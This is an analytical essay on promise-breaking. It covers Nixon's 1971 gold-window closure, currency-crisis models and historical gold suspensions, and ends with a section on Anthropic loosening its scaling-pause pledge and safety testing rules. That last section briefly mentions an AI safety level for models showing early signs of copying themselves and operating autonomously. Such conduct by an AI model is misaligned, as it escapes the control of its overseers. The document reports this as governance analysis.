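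Burns thought that closing the gold window immediately carried serious risks. He expected that Nixon would be blamed for devaluing the dollar and that *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, would announce the collapse of capitalism. He also expected that thin profit margins in world trade would vanish once exchange rates moved, and that other countries would retaliate. In his private journal, transcribed by the Ford Library as *Transcript of Arthur F. Burns' Handwritten Journals* (2007), he wrote that he feared trade and currency wars like those of the 1930s. He had some evidence that a milder course could work, because the French finance minister and, later, the Japanese ambassador had assured him that an import surcharge would quickly change exchange rates.

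Haldeman's notes do not always clearly separate the speakers, but Connally appears to have answered that the United States could not cover its liabilities: "We're broke. Anyone can topple us." He asked why they kept worrying about other countries. When Burns said that central banks would not ask for gold if Washington took the domestic measures, Connally replied that "they'll just nibble us to death". McCracken wanted to close the gold window and let the dollar float. Burns wrote that no one else embraced his argument, but Haldeman recorded Volcker as agreeing with Burns, though Volcker expected less of a disaster. Volcker's main condition was that negotiations follow promptly.

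That evening Nixon told Haldeman that he leaned towards Burns, and asked that Shultz and John Ehrlichman, his domestic adviser, try to persuade Connally. At 4:30 the next morning he telephoned Haldeman to say that closing the gold window might be good after all, according to Haldeman's diary in the Nixon Library's *August 14, 1971*. By 8:40 he was "almost around to Connally's view", and by the afternoon he had decided and wanted only to persuade Burns to go along. Haldeman recorded no overnight news that would explain the change.

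According to Burns, Nixon reasoned that if he kept the gold window open and negotiated new exchange rates, the arrangement might break down in 1972, just before the election, so it was better to take the criticism now. Burns concluded that Nixon was "governed mainly, if not entirely, by a political motive". He wrote this a week after losing the argument, so his judgement of Nixon's motive deserves some caution. Haldeman's notes contain the same worry about a collapse shortly before the election, although they seem to attribute the words to Burns.

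The Camp David records are unusually useful for testing the claim that powerful actors keep promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Burns and Connally argued at length about how much harm breaking the promise would do, and they made their estimates before anyone could know the result. Nixon's decision followed the lower estimate. This fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one. Nixon considered the harm to himself as well as to the country. A collapse in October 1972 would have hurt the United States about as much as one in October 1973, but only the earlier one could have lost him the presidency.

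### How Nixon presented it

Nixon had rehearsed the wording on 12 August, before he heard Burns's case. The United States would say that speculation had forced it to protect the dollar, that it was "temporarily closing the gold window", and that it was ready to discuss a better and more stable system. At that point he wanted Connally to make a brief statement outside prime time, because there was "no use to stir up a lot of people about things they don't understand". By Saturday the statement had become part of a televised address of about twenty minutes, in which Nixon planned to put the gold decision last.

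Nixon's advisers at Camp David did not agree on what "temporarily" meant. Burns thought Shultz wanted a floating dollar permanently, while Connally and Volcker wanted one "for some vague purpose or period". Nixon's wording tied the suspension to a new international agreement, which left open the possibility that the United States would never again sell gold at 35 dollars an ounce. The word was therefore not quite a lie, but it let foreign governments hope for a return to convertibility that no one at Camp David had committed to. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon told his advisers on 2 November to presume that there would be no return to convertibility in any form.

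The attack on speculators was only partly true. Private investors had been selling dollars heavily, but they had no claim on the Treasury's gold. The decision took that claim away from allied governments, several of which had been holding back to help Washington. Burns made this point when Connally warned against leaving the country "in the hands of the money changers", replying that the money changers were the world's central bankers.

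Combining the suspension with popular measures also helped. Stein argued that trade unions would respect a wage freeze in an international crisis but not on domestic grounds alone. Nixon expected people to applaud the freeze, the tax cuts and the import tax, but to be frightened by the gold decision. McCracken hoped the freeze would counterbalance the gold decision. Peterson thought that businessmen would like a bold package, and that leaving gold out would look timid if events forced a decision on it later.

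Burns kept his objections private because he felt that the chairman of the Federal Reserve could not responsibly question the gold decision in public, and because he was not certain that he was right. According to the diary in the Nixon Library's *August 15, 1971*, he told the White House staff hours before the speech, "You can quote me as saying I support this program fully." Nixon had told Haldeman that morning to "build a mythology" about the weekend, with Connally as quarterback and himself as coach. The staff planned to say that Nixon had made the decision 60 days earlier. In private, Nixon said he had made it three months earlier and that they were only doing now what they would have done in January.

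### The surcharge as a lever

The 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports gave foreign governments a reason to negotiate after the United States had stopped converting their dollars into gold. At 360 yen to the dollar, for example, a Japanese radio priced at 3,600 yen would cost an American importer 10 dollars, or 11 with the surcharge. If Japan raised the yen by 10 percent, to about 327 to the dollar, the radio would cost 11 dollars without the surcharge. Japan could replace an American tax with a change in its own exchange rate, which would also make American goods cheaper in Japan.

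McCracken pointed out that the import tax would tend to hold the dollar up, when the purpose of floating was to let it fall. By reducing imports, the tax would also reduce the number of dollars Americans sold for foreign money. Connally admitted this but still wanted the tax. Volcker would have kept it in reserve as a threat, and Burns wanted a six-month limit so that other countries would not see it as aggression. Nixon said the tax was meant to set the stage for negotiation. A 2022 review in The Foreign Service Journal of a history of the meeting describes the 10 percent rate as somewhat arbitrary.

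A settlement came slowly because Nixon and Connally liked having leverage over other governments. The United States asked for a $13 billion improvement in its annual balance on goods and services, which foreign governments considered far too ambitious. According to a diary entry in the Nixon Library (1971), Peterson was alarmed in late August that Volcker was going into the negotiations with no guidance. On 10 September Nixon told Burns and Connally that some "demagoging" was good politics and that a settlement should wait until after the election. Burns gave him a list, by country, of the trade and currency restrictions imposed since 15 August, and kept warning that delay would split the Western alliance. Connally reportedly said that he had not taken the system apart "to put it back at a cheap price".

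Nixon changed course in November, after Burns and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, pressed him about the political damage. He wanted progress at a meeting of finance ministers in Rome, and he wanted credit for the final deal through his own summit meetings. He and President Pompidou of France agreed on the deal's outline in the Azores on 14 December. The United States would drop the surcharge and raise the official gold price to 38 dollars. France would leave its gold price unchanged, which would make the franc more expensive in dollars. Both presidents expected the mark and the yen to rise as well.

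### Whether it was lawful

The IMF's Articles of Agreement did not require the United States to sell gold. Article IV required each member to keep exchange rates on its territory close to the official rates, normally within 1 percent. A country that freely bought and sold gold with other monetary authorities counted as meeting this duty. The United States had chosen that method, while other members bought and sold currencies, usually dollars. On 15 August, Connally notified the Fund that the United States no longer freely bought and sold gold to settle international transactions. He added that it would continue to work with the Fund to promote stable exchange rates.

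The United States could end gold sales without breaking the Articles, but those sales had excused it from holding exchange rates steady by other means. It adopted no other means and let the dollar float, which the Articles did not permit. Legal commentators have generally identified the float as the breach. The Fund noted Connally's letter and imposed no penalty. It would have struggled to single out the United States, because Canada and Germany were already floating their currencies and other countries soon did the same.

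Foreign governments had a firmer legal complaint about the temporary import surcharge than about the end of the gold promise, which had rested mainly on repeated American assurances. At Camp David, Shultz had suggested that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty, gave the president enough authority to impose the surcharge without Congress. But in September a working party of the treaty's members concluded that the surcharge was incompatible with the agreement wherever it raised duties above the maximum rates the United States had accepted.

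### How the promise ended

Finance ministers of the ten main industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 17 and 18 December 1971 and agreed on new fixed exchange rates. They let currencies move up to 2.25 percent either side of those rates instead of 1 percent. The United States accepted a higher gold price, which Nixon had rejected in 1969, but did not resume selling gold at the new price of 38 dollars an ounce. The administration had still not sent Congress the bill needed to change the price when Pompidou complained to Nixon on 4 February 1972. It sent the bill a few days later.

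The Smithsonian rates did not last. Britain floated the pound in June 1972, and that September IMF members set up a committee to design a reformed system, as the Office of the Historian notes. In February 1973 the United States devalued the dollar again by raising the official gold price to $42.22 an ounce. By March another crisis had begun, and the German chancellor, Willy Brandt, wrote to Nixon about it in a message included in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXI*. The main European countries and Japan then stopped defending fixed rates against the dollar.

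A central bank that held 35 million dollars on 14 August 1971 had a claim to a million ounces of gold. The same dollars were worth about 921,000 ounces at the Smithsonian price and about 829,000 at the price of February 1973, but the bank could not exchange them for gold at either price. The suspension began as temporary but was still in force in 1978, when an amendment to the IMF Articles abolished the official price of gold and let each member choose its own exchange arrangements, provided it did not tie its currency to gold. The amendment removed the rules under which the suspension could have been lifted.

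### Forced or chosen

On one reading, Nixon only acknowledged what had already happened. Before he took office, a task force had told him that the dollar was in practice inconvertible, since any large demand for gold would lead the United States to stop exchanging dollars for it. By July 1971 foreign official claims far exceeded the US gold stock, and Volcker told a colleague that they might get through the next weekend or two "but not much further". The historian Luke Nichter, interviewed by the Nixon Foundation, says that the system had served its purpose once Europe and Japan had recovered, and that it was unreasonable to expect the United States to keep paying for it.

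Gowa gives more weight to what American officials wanted. She argues that they agreed, well before the crisis, that the monetary system should not constrain domestic economic policy or foreign policy, and that they closed the window when the system threatened to do so. She calls Nixon's choice at Camp David "largely illusory" because the flood of dollars and two years of Treasury policy had already settled it. In a separate study of the same policy, the political scientist John Odell also looks beyond market pressure to American power and the beliefs of the officials in charge.

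The amount of gold left supports Gowa's emphasis on domestic freedom. About 10 billion dollars' worth remained, or some 285 million ounces, and the United States still holds most of it. At the rate of net sales to foreign countries in the second quarter of 1971, the stock would have lasted more than five years, though a run would have drained it much faster, and 3 billion dollars of British conversions could have started one. Even so, the Treasury stopped selling gold at a floor it had set for itself, when West Germany, its largest creditor, was still not asking for any.

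Gowa's claim that the choice was illusory is harder to accept. Nixon spent Friday night leaning towards Burns's plan, which would have kept the gold window open at least until the first serious run. That run might have come within days, but the plan would have tested whether the freeze and the surcharge could calm the markets, and let the United States ask its allies for new exchange rates before it broke its promise to them.

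Some retreat from the price of 35 dollars an ounce was probably unavoidable by 1971, because foreign dollar claims had far outgrown US gold reserves. But the administration could have raised the price, as it did four months later, accepted slower growth, or sought agreement with other countries first. It rejected these options because they threatened jobs, the president's standing or his re-election, and because it expected other countries to tolerate what it did instead.

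## When it pays to break a promise

At Camp David, Burns and Connally argued about whether the United States would lose more by closing the gold window or by keeping it open. Economists have since modeled that choice to explain why a government may want to break a promise it made in good faith, and how doubt can make a promise too hard to keep even if the government could have kept it had people trusted it. Several governments had suspended gold payments before 1971, and some later resumed them at the old price, so we can test the theory on more than one case.

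### Why a promiser changes course

A government can make a promise sincerely, keep the same aims, learn nothing new, and still want to break the promise when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, uses the example of a flood plain. Suppose that building houses there instead of on higher ground would benefit the owners by $10 million, that levees would cost $40 million, and that without levees a flood would eventually do $100 million of damage. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so the government announces that it will never pay for levees. Once the houses are up, though, levees cost less than the damage they would prevent, so the government builds them. People who foresee this build on the plain, and the public pays for the levees.

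The announcement could influence people only before they built. Once the houses are there, the government compares the cost of levees with the damage from a flood and ignores how the expectation of levees affected the decision to build. In general, a planner who sets policy in advance counts the effect of expected policy on what people do beforehand, while one who decides later ignores it. They choose the same policy only if people's early decisions do not depend on what they expect, or if those decisions do not matter. In this example, a law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

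Kydland and Prescott also apply the argument to inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when people forecast inflation correctly, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds the forecast. The government counts each point of unemployment as one unit of harm and the harm from inflation as one-sixteenth of its square, so 4 percent inflation also counts as one unit. It promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise and the government keeps it, the total harm is 5 units. If it surprises them with 4 percent inflation, unemployment drops to 3 percent and the total harm is only 4, so the government is tempted to break its promise. But people who understand the temptation expect 4 percent from the start. Unemployment then stays at 5 percent, inflation is 4 percent, and the total harm is 6, which is worse than if the government had been unable to inflate at all.

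Promising to sell gold at a fixed price is one way for a government to prevent itself from inflating, or at least to make inflating painful, because it loses gold if it creates too much money. Time inconsistency also makes a broken promise poor evidence that the promiser lied, and initial sincerity poor evidence that the promise will last.

### The keep-or-break rule

Whether a government gives in to the temptation to break a promise depends on the penalty. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) studied governments that had promised to hold an exchange rate, as did other economists who took up the approach. In these models, the government keeps its promise while k, its loss from keeping the promise over some period, is less than c, its loss from breaking it. The value of k depends on what other people believe.

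Suppose a government exchanges its currency for gold at a fixed price. Breaking that promise would cost it 6 billion dollars, mostly because lenders would charge it more in future. If holders of the currency trust the promise, keeping it costs 4 billion, since the government has to hold interest rates somewhat higher than it would like. If they doubt the promise, they redeem early and demand more interest on whatever they still hold, which raises the cost of keeping it to 7 billion. Breaking the promise therefore costs less than keeping it only if holders doubt it, so the government does what they expect in either case. When doubt leads a government to break its promise in this way, economists call it a self-fulfilling run.

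Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, reduced these models to a few lines of algebra. Let g be the gap between the promised exchange rate and the one the government would choose if it had no reputation to protect. Keeping the promise costs (ag)² when people trust it and ((a + b)g)² when they do not, where a measures how much the gap itself hurts and b how much the expectation of a devaluation adds. Both outcomes are possible when

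(ag)² < c < ((a + b)g)².

With a gap of 10 percent, a = 0.2 and b = 0.065, the two costs are 4 and roughly 7, as in the example. With a gap of 5 percent, they are 1 and about 1.8, so no amount of doubt could make breaking the promise worthwhile at c = 6. With a gap of 16 percent, keeping the promise costs more than 10 even with complete trust. A run can therefore break a promise only if the promise is already under strain.

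If breaking the promise cost 8 billion instead of 6 billion, the promise would survive the run under the weak version of the claim about pledges but fail under the strong version. The example also shows how an honest observer could misjudge a broken promise. Anyone who measured the burden in the week of the break would find that it was 7 billion and conclude that the government had no choice, although the burden was 4 billion a month earlier, before the doubts began.

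The damage from breaking a promise is harder to observe, and Krugman doubts that even governments know how much they would suffer until someone tests them. Sweden fought off an attack on its currency in September 1992 by raising its central bank's marginal interest rate to an extraordinary level, but gave in to another attack on 19 November. Argentina held its peso at one dollar in the mid-1990s through a banking crisis and unemployment above 20 percent, which surprised many observers, including Krugman. This is awkward for the strong version, even though Argentina gave up the peg in 2002.

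### Whether doubt is enough

If runs can be self-fulfilling, a government that breaks its promise can blame the people who panicked, as Nixon blamed speculators. Krugman accepts that runs can be self-fulfilling but thinks this matters less than it seems to, because the burden of keeping a promise often grows in a way everyone can foresee. Suppose that in the earlier example the burden rises by 1.5 billion a year, while breaking the promise still costs 6 billion.

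| Year | Cost of keeping if trusted | Cost of keeping if doubted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |

In year 4 the government will break the promise even if everyone trusts it. Holders know this in year 3, so they redeem then, the burden jumps to 8.5, and the promise fails a year early. Holders can foresee that too, so they redeem in year 2, when a run raises the burden to 7, which is already enough to break the promise. A run in year 1 would fail because the burden would reach only 5.5, below the required 6. The promise therefore breaks in year 2, the first year a run can succeed, and this timing doesn't depend on panic.

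When a decline is possible but not certain, the range in which a run might or might not happen shrinks but doesn't disappear. Suppose a run can succeed once the currency is 10 percent overvalued, and the government would abandon the promise without a run at 20 percent. If there is an even chance that things will get worse, then under Krugman's condition the promise can survive only until the currency is about 13 percent overvalued.

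In a comment printed with Krugman's paper, Obstfeld objected that the decline depends partly on what people expect. Unions that expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which makes the country's exports more expensive and the devaluation more attractive. Expecting a devaluation also raises interest rates, which adds to the public debt. He compared governments to banks, some of which are sound, some insolvent, and some able to recover only if their depositors leave them alone. France was his best example. Speculators forced it to loosen its exchange-rate commitment in August 1993, yet two years later the franc had lost little against the mark, which is hard to explain if the decline had made devaluation inevitable.

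Morris and Shin take a third position in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. The two outcomes in the simple example depend on everybody knowing exactly how strong the government is and knowing that everybody else knows it. Morris and Shin instead give each speculator a slightly inaccurate reading. A speculator with a very bad reading sells whatever the others do, and one with a very good reading never sells. Speculators with slightly less extreme readings can work out that many others will have received the extreme ones, and they act accordingly. The same reasoning then applies to readings closer to the middle, until only one outcome is left for each state of the economy. That outcome depends on the economy's strength, how much money can move quickly and how much it costs to speculate, so a government could make its promise safer by changing either of the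 last two.

The run on the dollar had the kind of cause Krugman describes, but it came later than his account predicts. *I Don’t Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) interprets 1971 to 1973 as a series of speculative attacks on the dollar's exchange rates. It traces them to a permanent rise in American credit growth in the 1960s, when capital was moving more freely across borders. Anyone who watched the gold stock could see this trend. By Krugman's logic, the run on the gold should have come as soon as it could succeed, perhaps in 1966 or 1967, when official dollar claims overtook the gold. But his argument assumes many small investors who each gain by getting out first, and only a few dozen governments had the right to gold. West Germany, which had the most to redeem, had its own reasons for holding back. The run was probably delayed by several years because the creditors were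 few and needed American goodwill.

### How much a dominant issuer can promise

The issuer of the world's main reserve currency also has a reason to put its own promise at risk. Foreigners accept a low return on its debt because they regard it as safe, so the issuer pays less interest. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, as French finance minister, complained of this as America's "exorbitant privilege". *A Model of the International Monetary System* (Farhi and Maggiori, 2016) models an issuer that has this privilege but cannot fully commit to avoiding devaluation. It sells debt to the rest of the world, and if bad times follow, it can devalue to reduce the real amount it repays.

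Suppose investors who trust the issuer ask for 10 percent interest over the life of the debt, and those who expect a devaluation ask for 32 percent. (In the full model, the lower rate rises as the issuer sells more debt, but this example holds it fixed.) A devaluation would reduce repayments by 30 percent and cost the issuer $396 billion in other ways.

| Debt issued (billion dollars) | Saved by devaluing if investors trust | Saved by devaluing if investors doubt | Zone |
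|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 297 | 356 | Safety |
| 1,100 | 363 | 436 | Instability |
| 1,300 | 429 | 515 | Collapse |

With these figures, the safety zone ends at 1,000 billion and the collapse zone begins at 1,200 billion. The issuer never gains by devaluing at 900 billion, and always gains at 1,300 billion if the bad times arrive. At 1,100 billion, whether it gains depends on what investors expect, as in the example with costs of 4 and 7.

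In Farhi and Maggiori's version of the Triffin dilemma, an issuer facing heavy demand for its debt can stop at 1,000 billion and be safe, or sell up to 1,200 billion, earn more, and risk a run. It sells more if it thinks a run is unlikely enough. The issuer bears more responsibility than in Triffin's own version because it chooses its exposure. Farhi and Maggiori also find that the issuer may sell too much from the world's point of view, since it ignores part of the losses a collapse would cause everyone else. No lender is large enough to rescue a country the size of the United States the way a central bank can rescue a commercial bank.

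An issuer that has also fixed the price of gold cannot set interest rates to fight a recession, so devaluing has the further benefit of stimulating the economy. Farhi and Maggiori think this benefit mattered in Britain in 1931 and in the United States in 1933 and again from 1971 to 1973. Their view fits Nixon's preoccupation with unemployment.

An extended version of the model also explains what an issuer loses by breaking its promise. An issuer that devalues risks losing its privilege, and with it the profit it could expect from being trusted in future. Competition from other issuers reduces that profit, and so reduces the penalty for devaluing. The United States had no serious rival as an issuer in 1971, so by this account it had a great deal to lose. Nixon's decision suggests that he either expected to keep most of the privilege anyway or cared more about the next fifteen months.

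### Promises with an exit

In the models above, a promise ends when it is broken. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that before 1914 the leading countries' promise to exchange notes for gold at a fixed price had an escape clause. They could suspend the exchange during a major war and for some time afterwards, but then had to resume it at the original price, even if that meant forcing other prices down. A suspension on those terms did not break the promise.

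The clause was valuable because wars are expensive and sudden. A government that paid for one entirely from taxes would have to raise them steeply just when it most needed people to work and invest. Borrowing spreads the burden, and lenders who believe the government will return to gold will accept lower interest rates. If paper pounds have fallen to 80 percent of their old gold value, someone who lends 100 of them gives up gold worth 80 pounds and expects repayment worth 100. Once the war is over, the government would do better to repay in depreciated paper, so the escape clause postpones the time inconsistency rather than removing it.

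Bordo and Kydland accept that an ideal rule would list many exceptions. But the more exceptions there are, the harder it is for the public to tell whether the government is following the rule or making excuses, so a workable rule may include only the most important one. War is a suitable exception because everyone can see whether a country is at war, whereas not everyone can see, say, what a rival company's safety standards are. Obstfeld is more pessimistic in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. He finds that a well-designed escape clause can help in principle, but a government with limited credibility may end up far worse off than if it had fixed its exchange rate irrevocably. If people suspect that the government will use the clause too readily, their precautions can push it into doing so.

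Britain had a smaller escape clause that worked well. From 1844 the law limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. In the banking panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Treasury sent the Bank a letter allowing it to exceed the limit, while the Bank went on paying gold for notes. The Bank used this permission only in 1857. In the other two panics, the announcement was enough to calm people. Under the keep-or-break rule, the letters removed the doubt that would have made the promise harder to keep.

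Governments that suspended without a credible plan to return paid more to borrow. Italy left gold in 1866 to pay for a war with Austria, and stayed off until 1883 while it ran large deficits. In those years investors wanted over 2 percentage points more a year on Italian government bonds than on French ones, after allowing for exchange-rate movements. The gap almost vanished while Italy was back on gold, returned to about 2 points after a second suspension in 1894, and fell to half a point after 1902, by which time Italy was behaving much as if it were still on gold. Two points on a debt of a billion lire comes to 20 million lire a year. The gap is one of the few direct measures of what breaking a promise costs, though it is probably too high, because the deficits would have worried investors anyway.

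### Britain's two returns

The Bank of England obtained the government's permission to stop paying gold for its notes on 26 February 1797, when a French invasion threatened and a run on the country banks was draining the Bank's gold. The order recommended resuming payments by 24 June, but Britain did not resume them until 1821.

The war with France, which lasted until 1815, accounts for most of the delay. A parliamentary report of 1810 had urged a return to gold within two years even if the fighting continued, and the government refused. After the peace, the Bank asked for postponements as the target dates of 1816 and 1818 approached. Bordo and Kydland treat these as departures from the rule, since the emergency was over. Yet for most of the period almost nobody in Parliament or the press proposed staying off gold or returning at a lower value for the pound. The debate was about whether the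 paper pound had really lost value and who was to blame.

In July 1819, Parliament passed a law that restored gold payments in stages. The government repaid debts to the Bank, the Bank reduced its note issue, and prices fell, which hurt borrowers. If a farmer owed 100 pounds when wheat sold for 1 pound a bag, and the price then dropped to 16 shillings (80 percent of a pound), he had to sell 125 bags instead of 100 to repay the debt. Farming interests and the manufacturers of Birmingham campaigned unsuccessfully for a cheaper pound in the year before gold payments resumed.

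The second suspension followed a similar course. Britain legally stayed on the gold standard during the First World War but prevented people from converting their money into gold, and it formally left the standard in March 1919. An official committee had already recommended returning at the old rate of 4.867 dollars to the pound. The Bank of England began to push prices down in early 1920, and by December 1922 the pound was close to the old rate. French and Belgian troops then occupied the Ruhr in a dispute over German reparations, and Britain waited until 28 April 1925, when Winston Churchill, as Chancellor, announced the return.

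This time the opponents included labour, industry and the economist John Maynard Keynes. Most of them, though not Keynes, objected more to the deflation than to the old rate. Unemployment among insured British workers was above 10 percent in nearly every year from 1921 to 1929. Weak export markets were partly responsible, but the effort to restore the pound made unemployment worse.

Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's return to gold in 1821 helped it finance the First World War. Borrowing covered about 40 percent of its spending on the French wars and 64 percent in the First World War, while the share covered by taxes fell from 58 percent to 32 percent. Lenders may have been more willing to trust Britain because it had returned to gold, though a century of growth in London's financial markets must also have helped.

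The restored promise lasted six years. In September 1931, after a run on sterling to which French withdrawals had contributed, Britain left gold again and never went back. It was not at war, unemployment was very high, and devaluation offered relief. The government had put its people through a decade of deflation to honour the promise, but gave it up when the run again made it harder to keep. A promise in the instability zone would be expected to behave this way, so a successful return is weak evidence that the promise will last.

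### The greenbacks

The United States suspended gold payments to finance the Civil War. From 1862 it issued paper notes called greenbacks, presuming that holders would eventually be able to convert them to gold, but it didn't state when or how. In April 1866 Congress passed a law to withdraw the notes gradually and return to the pre-war gold price. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the law in February 1868.

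Over the next seven years, each side won some of the disputes. In 1869 Congress guaranteed that it would repay the principal of its bonds in gold, but in 1873 the government put 26 million dollars of retired greenbacks back into circulation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1870 that the laws creating the greenbacks were unconstitutional, then reversed itself in 1871. In 1875 a lame-duck Republican Congress voted, by a majority of one, to resume gold payments on 1 January 1879. The presidential election of 1876 was fought partly over whether to go through with this, and the candidate most committed to gold won by a single electoral vote. The government resumed gold payments on schedule, at the old price.

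American wholesale prices roughly halved between the end of the war and 1879, so this return was even harder on debtors than Britain's. A farmer who borrowed in 1865 and whose prices fell with the average had to sell about twice as much to repay the same debt in 1879.

Bond buyers at the time were fairly confident of a result that looks like luck in hindsight. Bordo and Kydland cite work by Charles Calomiris, who estimated how quickly investors expected greenbacks to gain value by comparing the yields of bonds payable in greenbacks with those payable in gold. Investors' forecasts from 1869 to 1878 were nearly always close to what happened. The main exceptions were early 1869, when the promise to repay bonds in gold pleasantly surprised investors, and the first half of 1876, when the coming election threatened resumption.

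These returns count against the strong version of the claim, since both governments took on a heavy burden in peacetime to restore a promise they had already escaped. They fit the weak version better, except that a promise that is ruinous for a country can do little harm to the people who decide whether to keep it. Those people were often creditors, who gained from falling prices, while farmers and workers bore much of the cost. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's narrow franchise before 1821 held back the groups that wanted a cheaper pound, and that similar groups nearly won in the United States, where more people could vote.

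### Promises that stayed broken

France suspended gold payments in 1914 for the same reason as Britain and also meant to return. It had returned after suspending in 1848 and 1870, when the Bank of France controlled how many notes it issued. After the First World War, prices rose fast and the franc kept falling. France returned to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of the franc's old value, so the fact that war had justified the suspension did not guarantee that the government would restore what it had promised. According to Bordo and Kydland, Barry Eichengreen sees the French return as a compromise after a long struggle between debtors and creditors, and Britain's return in 1925 as a victory for creditors.

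In 1933, in peacetime, the United States deliberately broke its promise to pay in gold. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to raise prices after years of deflation, which meant reducing the gold value of the dollar. Many American bonds and mortgages, including the government's own bonds, contained gold clauses, which entitled the lender to payment in gold or its equivalent. On 5 June 1933 Congress declared these clauses unenforceable. In January 1934 the government raised the price of gold from 20.67 dollars an ounce to 35. The holder of a 1,000-dollar bond with a gold clause had been entitled to about 48 ounces of gold, worth 1,693 dollars at the new price, but now received 1,000 dollars.

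Bondholders sued, and in February 1935 the Supreme Court decided against them by five votes to four. It held that Congress had exceeded its powers in the case of the government's own bonds, but that the plaintiff had shown no loss for which he could recover damages. Enforcing the gold clauses would have increased what debtors owed by 69 percent in the middle of a depression, and there were far more debtors than in 1819, and they could vote. The price of 35 dollars an ounce that the United States later promised to foreign governments came from this broken promise. Congress permitted gold clauses in new contracts from 1977 but never revived the old ones.

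| Suspension | Trigger | Terms of return stated early on | Creditors' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1797 | War and a run on banks | A date, often postponed; old price assumed | Domestic and strong | Old price, 1821 |
| United States, 1862 | Civil war | No date until 1875; old price from 1866 | Domestic, strong but contested | Old price, 1879 |
| Britain, 1914 | War | Old price, no firm date | Domestic and strong | Old price, 1925 |
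| France, 1914 | War | Intention to resume | Domestic, in stalemate with debtors | Much lower value, 1928 |
| United States, 1933 | Depression and a decision to raise prices | None | Domestic, outvoted by debtors | Not reversed |
| United States, 1971 | Shrinking reserves and a flight from the dollar | None | Foreign governments | Not reversed |

Bordo and Kydland leave the Bretton Woods years out of their survey because they consider the period too far removed from the gold-standard rule, so applying their test to 1971 goes further than they do. Six cases are also too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Stated dates look the least important. Britain missed its own dates for 24 years, and the United States went thirteen years without setting one. A stated price probably mattered more, because lenders knew what they would get back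 and could hold the government to it.

All three suspensions that ended at the old price began with a war. Wars end, and the public does not suspect the treasury of causing them. The United States was fighting in Vietnam in 1971, but Nixon did not present the suspension as a wartime measure. American policy was partly responsible for the drain on the gold, and no event like a peace treaty was going to end it. Nixon said he was suspending convertibility "temporarily", which is the language of an escape clause, but he named no price, date or condition that would have obliged him to resume it.

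The clearest difference was in who the creditors were. In London in 1819 and Washington in 1875, people who stood to gain from a return to gold sat in the legislature or voted for its members. After August 1971, the only dollar holders with a claim to gold were foreign governments and central banks, which could complain or retaliate but could not vote an administration out. Americans who might have campaigned for gold at 35 dollars an ounce had lost the right to exchange dollars for gold in 1933.

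## How developers have withdrawn or loosened safety commitments

Anthropic ended its pause pledge by publishing a new version of a policy document, whereas governments ended their gold promises by order, statute or speech. Three earlier revisions of the document had already changed the rules around the pledge. Other developers have also rewritten their frameworks, often without listing what they changed.

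### The pledge as written in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The procedures were grouped into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write the definition before training a level 3 model.

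Anthropic also tried to make sure that it would stop in time. It would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute that worried it. If models became dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model at 99 units, just under the trigger, could grow to 396 before the next test, still well short of 600. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that customers would keep their access to existing models during one.

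The 2023 text made almost no allowance for competition. Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' models were what made it easier to find. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It envisaged loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, it would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" its own and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

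### Three revisions

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the pledge but relaxed some of the testing rules. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. The new version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines led to hurried tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. These explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, but it loosened both requirements after missing them.

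Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen the rules only if a rogue state was on the verge of causing a catastrophe. By version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last to contain the pledge, a footnote covered any leading developer that passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic wrote that its own models would then add little to the total risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

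The two revisions of 2025 were smaller. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. It argued that the dangers level 3 was meant to address did not require this protection. The same month it began applying level 3 safeguards to its models.

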